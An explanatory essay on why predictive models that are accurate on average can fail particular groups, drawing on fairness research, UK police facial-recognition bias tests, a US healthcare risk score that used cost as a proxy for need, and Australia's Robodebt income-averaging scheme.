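# Why algorithms that are accurate on average can fail whole groups of people, and why their makers may not know why

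## What can an average accuracy figure hide?

A predictive model is a rule that takes facts about a case and returns a prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a chest X-ray shows disease. Lenders, hospitals, employers, courts and welfare agencies use these models to help decide what happens to people. Many come from machine learning, in which a computer fits the rule to past examples instead of a programmer writing it. The usual evidence that a model works is a single number, the share of cases it gets right. That number can be high even when the model is wrong, repeatedly and in the same way, for one group of people. Speech recognition was an early example. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) pointed to recognisers with high overall accuracy but systematically high error on minority accents.

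### How a model gets its score

Training starts from examples with known answers. For a model of house prices, the examples are past sales, each listing the house's size, age and location (the inputs) and its sale price (the answer). A loss function measures how far off each prediction is as a number, called the loss, and the computer adjusts the model to make the average loss over all the examples as low as it can.

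A model may fit old examples well simply because it has memorised them, so developers hold some examples back as a test set and score the model on those. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) did this for US property-tax assessments in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*. They trained models on each county's earlier sales and tested them on the most recent year, which is roughly the position a real assessor is in.

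The simplest score for yes-or-no predictions is average accuracy, the number of correct predictions divided by the number of test cases. It combines two kinds of mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and a model flags 80 of the sick and 90 of the healthy. Its false negative rate, the share of people with the disease whom it misses, is 20%. Its false positive rate, the share of people without the disease whom it flags, is 90 out of 900, or 10%. Its average accuracy is 89%, slightly lower than the 90% a model would score by flagging nobody and missing every sick person.

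Many models return a score, such as an estimated risk, and people act on it (by ordering a follow-up scan or refusing a loan, for example) if it is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the sick but also flags more of the healthy. If people read the scores as risks, the scores also need to be calibrated, meaning that predicted risks match observed frequencies. Of all the people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should turn out to have the condition. But scores can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for a particular group. If the true frequency is 18% for nine-tenths of the people with a predicted risk of 20%, and 38% for the remaining tenth, the overall frequency is still 20%.

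A test set usually comes from the same source as the training examples, so a good score is mainly evidence of how the model will perform on similar data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) give the COVID-19 pandemic as an example in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. New variants, vaccination and earlier infections changed which groups of patients mattered clinically, so a model tuned to the groups from the first months could fail on groups that emerged later.

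### Two models for a million people

Imagine a population of one million, with 900,000 people in group A and 100,000 in group B. A developer has two candidate models.

| | Right for A | Right for B | Errors on A | Errors on B | All errors | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 97% | 77% | 27,000 | 23,000 | 50,000 | 95.0% |
| Model 2 | 95% | 93% | 45,000 | 7,000 | 52,000 | 94.8% |

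A developer who chooses by average accuracy picks Model 1, which leads by 0.2 percentage points. Group B, a tenth of the population, then accounts for 46% of the errors, and the model is nearly eight times as likely to be wrong about a member of B as about a member of A. Model 2 would have cut B's error rate from 23% to 7%. On a test set of 5,000 cases, the 0.2-point gap that decided the choice could easily be due to chance, but the 16-point gap among the 500 or so members of B is far too large for that.

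Model 2 makes 2,000 more mistakes than Model 1 in all, and 18,000 more on members of A. Someone who thinks every mistake counts the same, whoever it affects, has a reason to prefer Model 1. But that person would presumably still want to know about the trade-off, which the overall accuracy figures of 95.0% and 94.8% don't show.

The ranking also depends on the make-up of the test set. Model 2 is 2 points worse for A and 16 points better for B, so the two models tie when B makes up one-ninth of the cases. If B made up 12% of the test set instead of 10%, Model 2 would have the higher average. If B grew to 30% of the people the system is used on, a simple distribution shift, Model 1's accuracy would drop to 91% and Model 2's only to 94.4%.

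Other ways of summarizing the same results put Model 2 ahead. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) reports worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever subgroup the model does worst for. Model 2 scores 93% on this measure and Model 1 scores 77%. *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (2024) also reports the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, because large groups dominate the weighted mean. The unweighted mean is 94% for Model 2 and 87% for Model 1. Both measures require calculating accuracy for each group, as *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) does for the regions of Togo.

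### Why training has the same tendency

The developer above chose between two finished models. Training searches through a vast number of possible models, and it ranks them with the same weights. As Gourabathina and colleagues write it out, average loss is a sum over groups of each group's share multiplied by its own average loss. For two groups:

R = (0.9 × loss on A) + (0.1 × loss on B)

Reducing A's loss by one unit lowers this sum as much as reducing B's loss by nine units. So an adjustment that helps A a little and hurts B by less than nine times as much still lowers the sum, and the adjustment stays. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) uses the same 90% majority as an example. It calls 0.9 the natural weight for the larger group, and notes that a designer who does not want the smaller group overshadowed can raise that group's weight to as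 much as 0.5.

Minimising average loss does guarantee that no other model has a lower loss on every group, because such a model would also have a lower average. But of all the models with this property, it selects one that suits the large groups, because they have the most weight in the average.

*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme constructed example. One input predicts the outcome perfectly, but in opposite directions for two groups, so a positive value means "yes" for the majority and "no" for the minority. A linear rule multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The most accurate linear rule here is right about every member of the majority and wrong about every member of the minority. If the majority makes up 90% of the population, the rule's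 average accuracy is 90%. Adding group membership as an input does not solve the problem, because the decisive input still has the same weight for everyone, and no linear rule can do better than a coin toss on both groups at once.

The same pattern appears in real data, though less neatly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained an image model to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples, less than 1%. With standard training, plus a strong penalty to stop the model from memorising its examples, average test accuracy was 95.8% and worst-group accuracy was 37.8%. Accuracy for the worst group was also low on the training photographs, at 40.4%, as the weighted sum would lead one to expect. Training aimed at the worst-off group lowered average test accuracy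 to 93.5% and raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, a trade much like the one between Models 1 and 2. The drop in average accuracy can be much larger. On a set of chest X-rays, Gourabathina and colleagues got 88.6% on average and 41.7% for the worst group with standard training, compared with 79.6% and 75.3% with their own method.

The weights are only part of the explanation. When Sagawa and colleagues used only the ordinary, weaker penalty, the hair-colour model got at least 99.9% of every group right in training, leaving almost no loss to trade between groups. Its worst-group accuracy on new photographs was still only 41.1%, because what it had learned from a small number of examples did not carry over.

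Small groups have a second disadvantage, which is that they provide less training data. Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, study guaranteed upper limits on a group's error. If some available rule makes no errors on the group, the limit is roughly inversely proportional to the number of training examples from that group. If every available rule makes some errors, the limit applies to how far the group's error exceeds that of its best available rule, and it shrinks only with the square root of that number. Group B, with a ninth as many examples as A, would have a limit about nine times as high in the first case and three times as high in the second. These are worst-case limits, and actual errors may be well below them.

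### When a good average does no harm

None of this matters much if one model can serve every group well. Ardeshir and colleagues distinguish two situations. In the first, a single available rule is right for everybody. In the second, each group has a rule that is right for its own members, but there may be no single available rule that is right for all of them. In the first situation, whatever brings the model closer to the shared rule for A tends to do so for B, so the 0.9 and 0.1 make little difference.

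Small groups may even gain from sharing a model with a large one. *To Pool or Not To Pool* (2024) built an artificial data set of three groups, two of them small, and compared one shared model with separate models for each group. The shared model almost always had lower error on both small groups. The groups were similar enough that the benefit of the extra data outweighed the shared model's slight misfit.

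Smith and colleagues studied property tax using 26 million sales in 95% of US counties. Assessors who know little about individual houses estimate values too close to the local average, so they overvalue cheap houses and undervalue expensive ones, and the owners of cheap houses pay more than their share. When the researchers added property features to simulated assessment models, gains in accuracy coincided with gains in fairness more than 99% of the time. They defined fairness as tax in proportion to a home's value, rather than equal error rates, and they make clear that the two gains are not guaranteed to coincide. For example, raising the estimate for a cheap house that was undervalued makes the assessment more accurate but the tax less fair. Whether one model works for everyone therefore has to be checked separately in each field.

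When a single model doesn't work well for every group, the obvious alternative is a separate model for each, but the law often prevents this. Fallah and colleagues point out that lawyers commonly read the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as forbidding lenders to use different models for different groups. With a single model, someone has to decide how much weight to give each group's errors, and a developer who minimises average loss is weighting each group by the number of people in it.

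### Random and systematic error

It matters a great deal whether the errors on B fall on people at random or repeatedly on the same kind of person. Metrology, the science of measurement, distinguishes between random and systematic error. The JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the field's international vocabulary, defines systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats a measurement, and random error as the part that varies unpredictably. Random error is usually assumed to average out to zero. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy has a systematic error. In predictions about people, a systematic error is one that recurs for the same kind of case.

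Average accuracy counts random and systematic errors alike. If Model 1's errors on group B were random, with a fresh 23% chance of error each time, a second independent attempt would leave only about 5% of the group with a wrong answer both times. If the errors are systematic, the same 23,000 people get the same wrong answer again. A fixed model's errors are normally systematic. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told MIT Sloan that the big advantage of algorithms over people is their lack of noise, since they give the same output when given the same problem twice. But this consistency also means that asking again doesn't help someone the model has got wrong.

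The difference grows with the number of people one system decides for. Boston University's *Computers are Poor Decision-Makers for Ill-Defined Problems* compares human judgement to a potluck supper, where some guests bring too much food, others too little, and the total comes out about right. The comparison is a bit too favourable to human judgement, because wrongly granting one person a loan does not make up for wrongly refusing another, and loan officers can share a prejudice. But different officers do make somewhat different mistakes, so an applicant whom one misjudges has some chance with the next, and one officer's consistent error affects only the people that officer sees. When a model that decides for a million people makes the same error, it affects everyone of the kind the model gets wrong.

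A systematic error can be corrected once somebody knows about it, but according to a note to the JCGM definition, such errors and their causes may be unknown. How do these errors arise, and how do they spread from one decision to many? And why may the people who built the model be unable to say what went wrong, even when they have its code, data and test results?

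## How unequal are the errors when they are counted group by group?

Groups A and B were invented, but public bodies run systems with gaps at least as wide. One well-documented case is the software that UK police use to identify people from their faces. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, taken from CCTV for example, and the software compares it with about 19 million photographs of people in police custody. The *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, gives that figure and reports that police run around 25,000 searches a month.

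### The test of the police software

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the software, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, and published the results in December 2025 as *Facial Recognition Technologies*. The laboratory used photographs of 401 people, most of them actors and extras from agencies and the rest teenage police cadets. Some photographs were in the style of a custody photograph, and others were selfies or ordinary snapshots. The software searched a database of about 180,000 real custody images, with roughly 30,000 for each sex within each ethnic group (Asian, Black and white).

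In 3,513 searches, the database contained a photograph of the person in the picture. The software ranked that photograph first in 3,510 of those searches, or 99.9%, with almost no difference between groups.

But police also search for people who are not in the database. Some face in it will always be the most similar, so the software returns only faces whose similarity score is above a threshold. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people not in the database and measured the share that returned at least one face, which it calls the false positive identification rate. At a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 2.7% overall, but 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.

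The error rate for Black subjects was 5.5% overall, but it was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Error rates also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

These numbers support "far more often" better than any exact multiple. The 0.04% rate for white subjects has a standard error (a measure of how much chance could move it) of 0.04%, which is what a single false match among all the searches for white subjects would produce. One more would have halved the ratio, but the difference between the groups is very unlikely to be due to chance.

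A false match puts people in the database at risk, rather than the person in the submitted picture, because the software offers them to an officer as possible suspects. Most of these candidates belong to the same group as the person in the picture. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the mix of false candidates if the submitted pictures had the same demographic mix as arrests from 2020 to 2022. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests, but at a threshold of 0.7 they would be 9% of the top-ranked false candidates. White men made up 69% of the arrests and would be 29% of those candidates.

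The test differs from real use in ways that could make false matches either more or less common. The police database is about a hundred times larger, which gives every search more chances of a false match. It is presumably also much less balanced, and with fewer Black women in it, the software would have fewer to confuse with each other. CCTV stills are also usually worse than the test photographs. The percentages are still good evidence that the software treats groups differently, but they are not estimates of its error rates in police use.

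### What moving the threshold does

The same software can look fair or very unfair depending on the threshold. The middle columns below give false positive identification rates, and the last column gives the share of searches that found a person who was in the database.

| Threshold | All | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Right person found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 99.8% |
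| 0.75 | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |

As the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the false-match rate for Black subjects goes from more than 100 times the white rate to about four times, but the difference between the two rates grows from about 5 percentage points to 39. At 0.7, more than seven in ten searches for absent Black women return a false match. The system would seem to be getting fairer to someone who looked only at the ratio. Both measures are correct, but a reader needs the underlying rates to make sense of either.

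Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches, but the software then missed 2% of Asian subjects, 9% of white subjects and 13% of Black subjects who were in the database. A miss does little harm to the person in the picture, who stays unidentified, but it may matter a great deal to the victim of the crime. On these photographs, 0.85 looks like a reasonable compromise. It lowered the rate of correct matches by 1.6 percentage points compared with 0.8, and the remaining differences in false matches were not statistically significant.

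### Who knew, and what they did about it

Police leaders had faced this choice more than a year before the public heard of it. The journalists Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the episode in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates UK forces. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the laboratory had found more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned possible matches from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the order the following month.

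The exact dates are uncertain. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, a trade-press account of a later official inspection, the NPCC told chief constables of the new threshold in November 2024 and lowered it again later that month. The two accounts are compatible if chiefs heard about the bias in September and about the threshold only in November. In both accounts, the higher setting lasted for weeks.

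The forces' complaint is hard to assess because the percentages count searches that returned a possible match, not searches that found the right person. The fall from 56% to 14% is a large loss if most of the vanished matches were right, but mostly a gain if they were wrong. Biometric Update reports that both successful and false matches fell, but gives no numbers for either. In the laboratory, even raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct matches by only about 7 percentage points. Poor CCTV images or many false matches at the old setting might explain the much larger fall in the field. A sample of searches with known outcomes could have settled the question before anyone changed the threshold back.

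Wilding and Boffey found that Home Office tests in 2022, a year after a software upgrade, had already shown more false positives for women than for men and varying performance across racial groups. The deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data-protection regulator, called it disappointing that the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

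The Home Office said the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances". One such circumstance is that the person in the picture has no custody photograph, which is unlikely to be rare when police are looking for someone they cannot identify. Both the ministry and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. According to the Home Office summary, the success rate at the police setting is over 99% when the right person is in the database. On the laboratory's photographs, that suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, the range in which the gaps between groups are wide.

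The official defence is that people check the results. A trained operator and then an investigator must look at each possible match, and they must find other evidence before acting. The National Physical Laboratory left these checks out of its test, so the error rates above are for the software alone. In 2026 HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported on how well the checks work. Its announcement, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, acknowledged steps against bias but called for more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrest. Inspectors found that some investigators did not know they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes their finding that, in a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. Twenty-two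 forces sent in an incomplete audit return or none, so they could not show that they were checking their own use of the software.

Nobody has shown that the bias led to a wrongful arrest. Police forces had reported none from these searches by November 2025, and the inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any. Because the records are patchy, the absence of known cases is fairly weak evidence that there were none.

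The old algorithm was still in use when the campaign group Big Brother Watch responded to the inspection. The Home Office had expected to have a replacement running in 2026, but on 4 November 2026, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, it promised forces the new algorithm "from next year", along with a watchdog and a requirement for independent bias testing. Cognitec says that later versions of its product are more accurate and much less biased. Version 5.9 was current when the results came out, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

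### The replacement, and the cameras in Essex

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports much better results for the replacement, made by the company Idemia, on the same photographs. Idemia's similarity scores use a different scale. The highest score for two different people was 3,051 (leaving out a pair of identical twins), and the lowest for two pictures of the same person was 3,981. Any threshold between those scores gave no false matches and no misses for any group.

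Outside that range, the gaps between groups reappear. When the threshold was low enough to give a 5% false positive rate overall, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. At a very high threshold, the software missed about 10% of Black women and 5% of Black men, a statistically significant difference. So the new algorithm is fair at the right setting mainly because it makes no errors there.

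Idemia's algorithm also seems to distribute errors more evenly than Cognitec's. At a setting where its overall false positive rate was 2.0%, the rate was 1.5% for white subjects and 2.4% for Black subjects. At a similar overall rate of 2.7%, Cognitec's rates were 0.04% and 5.5%. At these settings, white people would get more false positives from Idemia's algorithm than from Cognitec's.

The Home Office now describes the new algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", which is more than the test can support. The test found no false matches in 3,914 searches, but the true rate could still be nearly 0.1%. Perhaps 600 of those searches were for Black women, so the rate for them could be about 0.5%. The test also used repeated pictures of the same people, which further weakens the evidence. The gap between 3,051 and 3,981 might also close if the algorithm had to search 19 million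 photographs or match blurred CCTV images. A trial on real police searches, with errors counted by group, would be much stronger evidence.

Police also use live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and compare them with a watchlist of wanted people. Essex Police commissioned a University of Cambridge study in which 188 actors walked past camera vans in Chelmsford. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that the cameras correctly identified about half the people on the watchlist, and were significantly more likely to do so if the person was Black.

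This gap is the reverse of the one in the police database test, where Black subjects were the hardest to find at a high threshold. In Essex the system was more accurate for Black people on the watchlist, which raised concern because a wanted Black person who walks past the van is more likely to be stopped than a wanted person who is not Black. Someone who had heard only that facial recognition "works worse on Black faces" would not have looked for this problem.

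The system made very few false matches in Essex, but four of the six people it misidentified were Black, while only a quarter of the sample was Black. The Cambridge researchers judged this unlikely to be due to chance alone. If each false match had a one-in-four chance of falling on a Black participant, four or more out of six would happen about 4% of the time. That is suggestive, but the result would have been unremarkable if one fewer of the six had been Black.

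The laboratory has tested the same company's software too. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences between groups at two of the thresholds tested, 55 and 63. Black men were again the most likely to be matched correctly, as Wilding and Booth note, and white men were the least likely. Essex Police paused the cameras, worked with the supplier, revised its procedures and then announced it was confident enough to start again.

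### Earlier tests of the same kind

Counting errors by group became common in this field after Buolamwini and Gebru published *Gender Shades* in 2018. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, an easier task than identifying someone. Their 1,270 pictures showed members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Microsoft's program was right 93.7% of the time overall, but it misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. IBM's error rates for the same groups were 34.7% and 0.3%.

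In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a far larger test, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, in which Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka ran 189 algorithms on 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. When the task was to decide whether two pictures showed the same person, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Differences in missed matches were usually much smaller. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the gap depends on how developers build a system, perhaps on whose faces they train it with. The most accurate algorithms also tended to be among those with the smallest differences between groups, much as with Idemia's.

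NIST has since turned the exercise into a running table of false match rates by sex, age and region of birth, and it adds new algorithms as developers submit them. In the editions up to 2025, large gaps between groups were still common, including among algorithms with very low overall error rates.

### Groups that nobody had labelled

All of these tests depended on records of each person's sex, age, ethnicity, skin tone or birthplace. Even with such records, the National Physical Laboratory gave no separate error rates for the 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity in the police test. Tests can also overlook a group because nobody thought of those people as a group.

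The standard example comes from *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging*, which Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues released in 2019 and published in 2020. In hidden stratification, a single label covers several distinct kinds of case, and a model does well on some and badly on others. The label here is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on an X-ray.

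The researchers trained a model on a large public collection of chest X-rays that were labeled for pneumothorax but not for whether there was a drain. A radiologist reviewed the positive test images and marked the ones with a drain, which were most of them. The researchers then scored the model separately on the images with and without a drain.

They used the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen X-ray with a collapsed lung than to a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

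| Collapsed lungs in the test | AUC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 13% |
| With a chest drain visible | 0.94 | 6% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 23% |

The model put nearly four times as many pairs in the wrong order when there was no drain. This is probably because it had partly learned to recognise the drain, a shortcut that predicted the label well in this collection of images.

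A patient with a chest drain has already been diagnosed and is being treated, so an alert from the software adds very little. A patient without one may have a collapsed lung that no doctor has noticed yet. The software might make a difference for these patients, because an untreated pneumothorax can get worse quickly and sometimes kills. The overall score of 0.87 therefore depended heavily on patients who hardly needed the model. A hospital that relied on that figure and bought the model to catch collapsed lungs early would get one that scored 0.77 at that task.

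Measuring performance separately for each subgroup, known as disaggregated evaluation, would have missed this if the developers had used only the usual categories. Scores could have looked much the same across age, sex and ethnic groups, because performance was good for some people in each group and bad for others.

The same researchers found a gap like the one for chest drains in a public set of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The AUC was 0.91 overall, but 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Worn cartilage is often harder to see than a screw in a bone. The researchers expected models to do worse on cases that are rare, hard to see or badly labelled, or that lack a cue that usually goes with the label. This gives a radiologist some idea of where to look, but an expert still has to suspect a particular subgroup and then go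 through the images by hand, which is why other researchers have tried to automate the search.

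## How can a system predict its target well and still decide wrongly?

People testing the police software or the X-ray model could establish the right answer, because the laboratory knew who was in each photograph and a radiologist could look at an X-ray again. In many other uses, nobody has recorded the quantity that matters. A hospital that wants to find the patients who most need extra care has no record of their need, but it does have their bills. Developers in this position train the model to predict something they can measure instead, such as the bills, which is called a proxy target. Even if a model predicts its proxy target well for every group, using it can still direct help, or demands for money, to the wrong people.

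### A score for extra medical care

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems buy software that ranks patients by risk. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Companies usually keep the details secret, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had the inputs, scores and target of one widely used product.

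They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all with health insurance, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For others above the 55th, the hospital asked their own doctors to consider enrolling them.

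The researchers then compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone corresponds to a 30% difference in death rates.

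So the score understated how ill Black patients were. But the software was built to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and it did that about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Counting errors separately by race would have turned up very little, because those would have been errors in predicting spending, not illness.

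### How equal illness becomes unequal cost

Illness leads to a bill only if the patient gets care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. When they held the specific illnesses constant, the difference was still $1,144.

Even insured patients may lack transport or be unable to leave a job or a child for an afternoon, and these problems are more common among the poor. Relations between patients and doctors also matter. In one trial the researchers cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. They also cite evidence that some doctors misjudge Black patients' pain. The researchers cannot tell from their own data how much each of these factors contributes.

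Suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees a specialist and has an operation, and the year's care costs $10,000. The other misses appointments because she cannot get time off work, so her insurance claims show fewer procedures and her care costs $8,200. A model trained on many such records learns, correctly, that people with records like hers also tend to cost less the next year, and it gives her a lower score. The hospital reads the score as a measure of need and offers the place to the first patient.

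Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, because the inputs still include the lower bills and missing procedures. A more accurate model would not prevent it either. Even a perfect forecast of spending would rank the second patient below the first, because her care will cost less.

Cost was a defensible target. Insurers record it carefully, sicker people cost more on average, and saving money is one of the programme's aims. The US Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used products by how well they predicted cost. The algorithm would have served an insurer that only wanted to forecast next year's bills well enough. But according to the evidence the researchers cite, these programmes don't reduce spending overall. They mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and a patient's total bill is a poor predictor of that risk.

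### What a different target changed

To estimate the effect on who gets help, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real score would probably raise it less, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no model can know in advance.

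The researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of inputs, each to predict a different target, and tested them on patients kept out of the training data. The middle columns below show the share of each outcome found among the roughly 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Model's target | All costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
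| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own target better than the other two did. A developer who compared all three on total costs would therefore have chosen the model built to predict them, which selected the fewest Black patients and found the least chronic illness. The other two look worse than that model only if spending is treated as what matters.

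Doctors did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score bands would have given 26.9%, so doctors' judgement could have made a larger difference.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide and confirmed the problem. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training process but changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

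The 84% refers to the gap in recorded illness at equal scores, not to the share of wrongly excluded patients who gained a place. It comes from an experiment during development, before any hospital had used the new score. In 2019 the researchers were working with the company, unpaid, to build broader health measures into a future version. That plan covered one company's product, so it is weak evidence about the scores hospitals buy now. A hospital can check its own score by repeating the comparison with its patients' scores, health records and race.

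### Robodebt

Much simpler systems can have the same fault. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. The scheme used no machine learning, and its central calculation was to divide a person's annual income by 26 to get a fortnightly average.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the scheme started from the yearly wages in the person's tax records. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by the country's National Anti-Corruption Commission, describes how the department spread those wages evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise.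 Anyone who could not do so received a demand for repayment.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, has no work in the other 13 and reports all of this correctly.

| | Each fortnight with work | Each fortnight without work | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and reported income | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |
| Apparent under-reporting | none | A$1,000 | A$13,000 |

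The yearly total is right, but all 26 fortnightly figures are wrong. The errors do not cancel out, because the scheme counted only the fortnights in which the average was higher than the income reported. As a result, a person who reported honestly appears to have hidden A$13,000.

For example, suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. A person who doesn't work in a given fortnight is entitled to the full A$600. If the department treats them as having earned A$1,000, it calculates an entitlement of only A$200 and reclaims A$400. Over 13 such fortnights, the false debt would reach A$5,200.

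Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but it repeatedly errs in the same direction for people who claim benefits when they are out of work and earn wages at other times. An expert witness to the later public inquiry, writing for The Conversation, singled out students, because the academic year does not match the tax year. Many of the people affected would also have had trouble finding evidence, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year. A person who got a letter in 2016 might need payslips from a casual job five years earlier.

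The department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. Not everyone paid, and The New Daily (2023) put the amount wrongly collected at more than A$750 million, from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government press statement, gave a higher count of victims, at more than 500,000.

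### What officials knew

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined how this had happened. According to NACC's summary, the inquiry found that the scheme was flawed from the start, did not calculate income as the law required, often gave inaccurate results and caused suffering to the people it pursued and their families. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the inquiry also linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

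Some officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014, the Department of Social Services, which did not run the scheme, had legal advice that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. The Royal Commission found that the proposal sent to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. The committee approved it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials as they prepared the proposal. He knew of the 2014 advice, according to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing.

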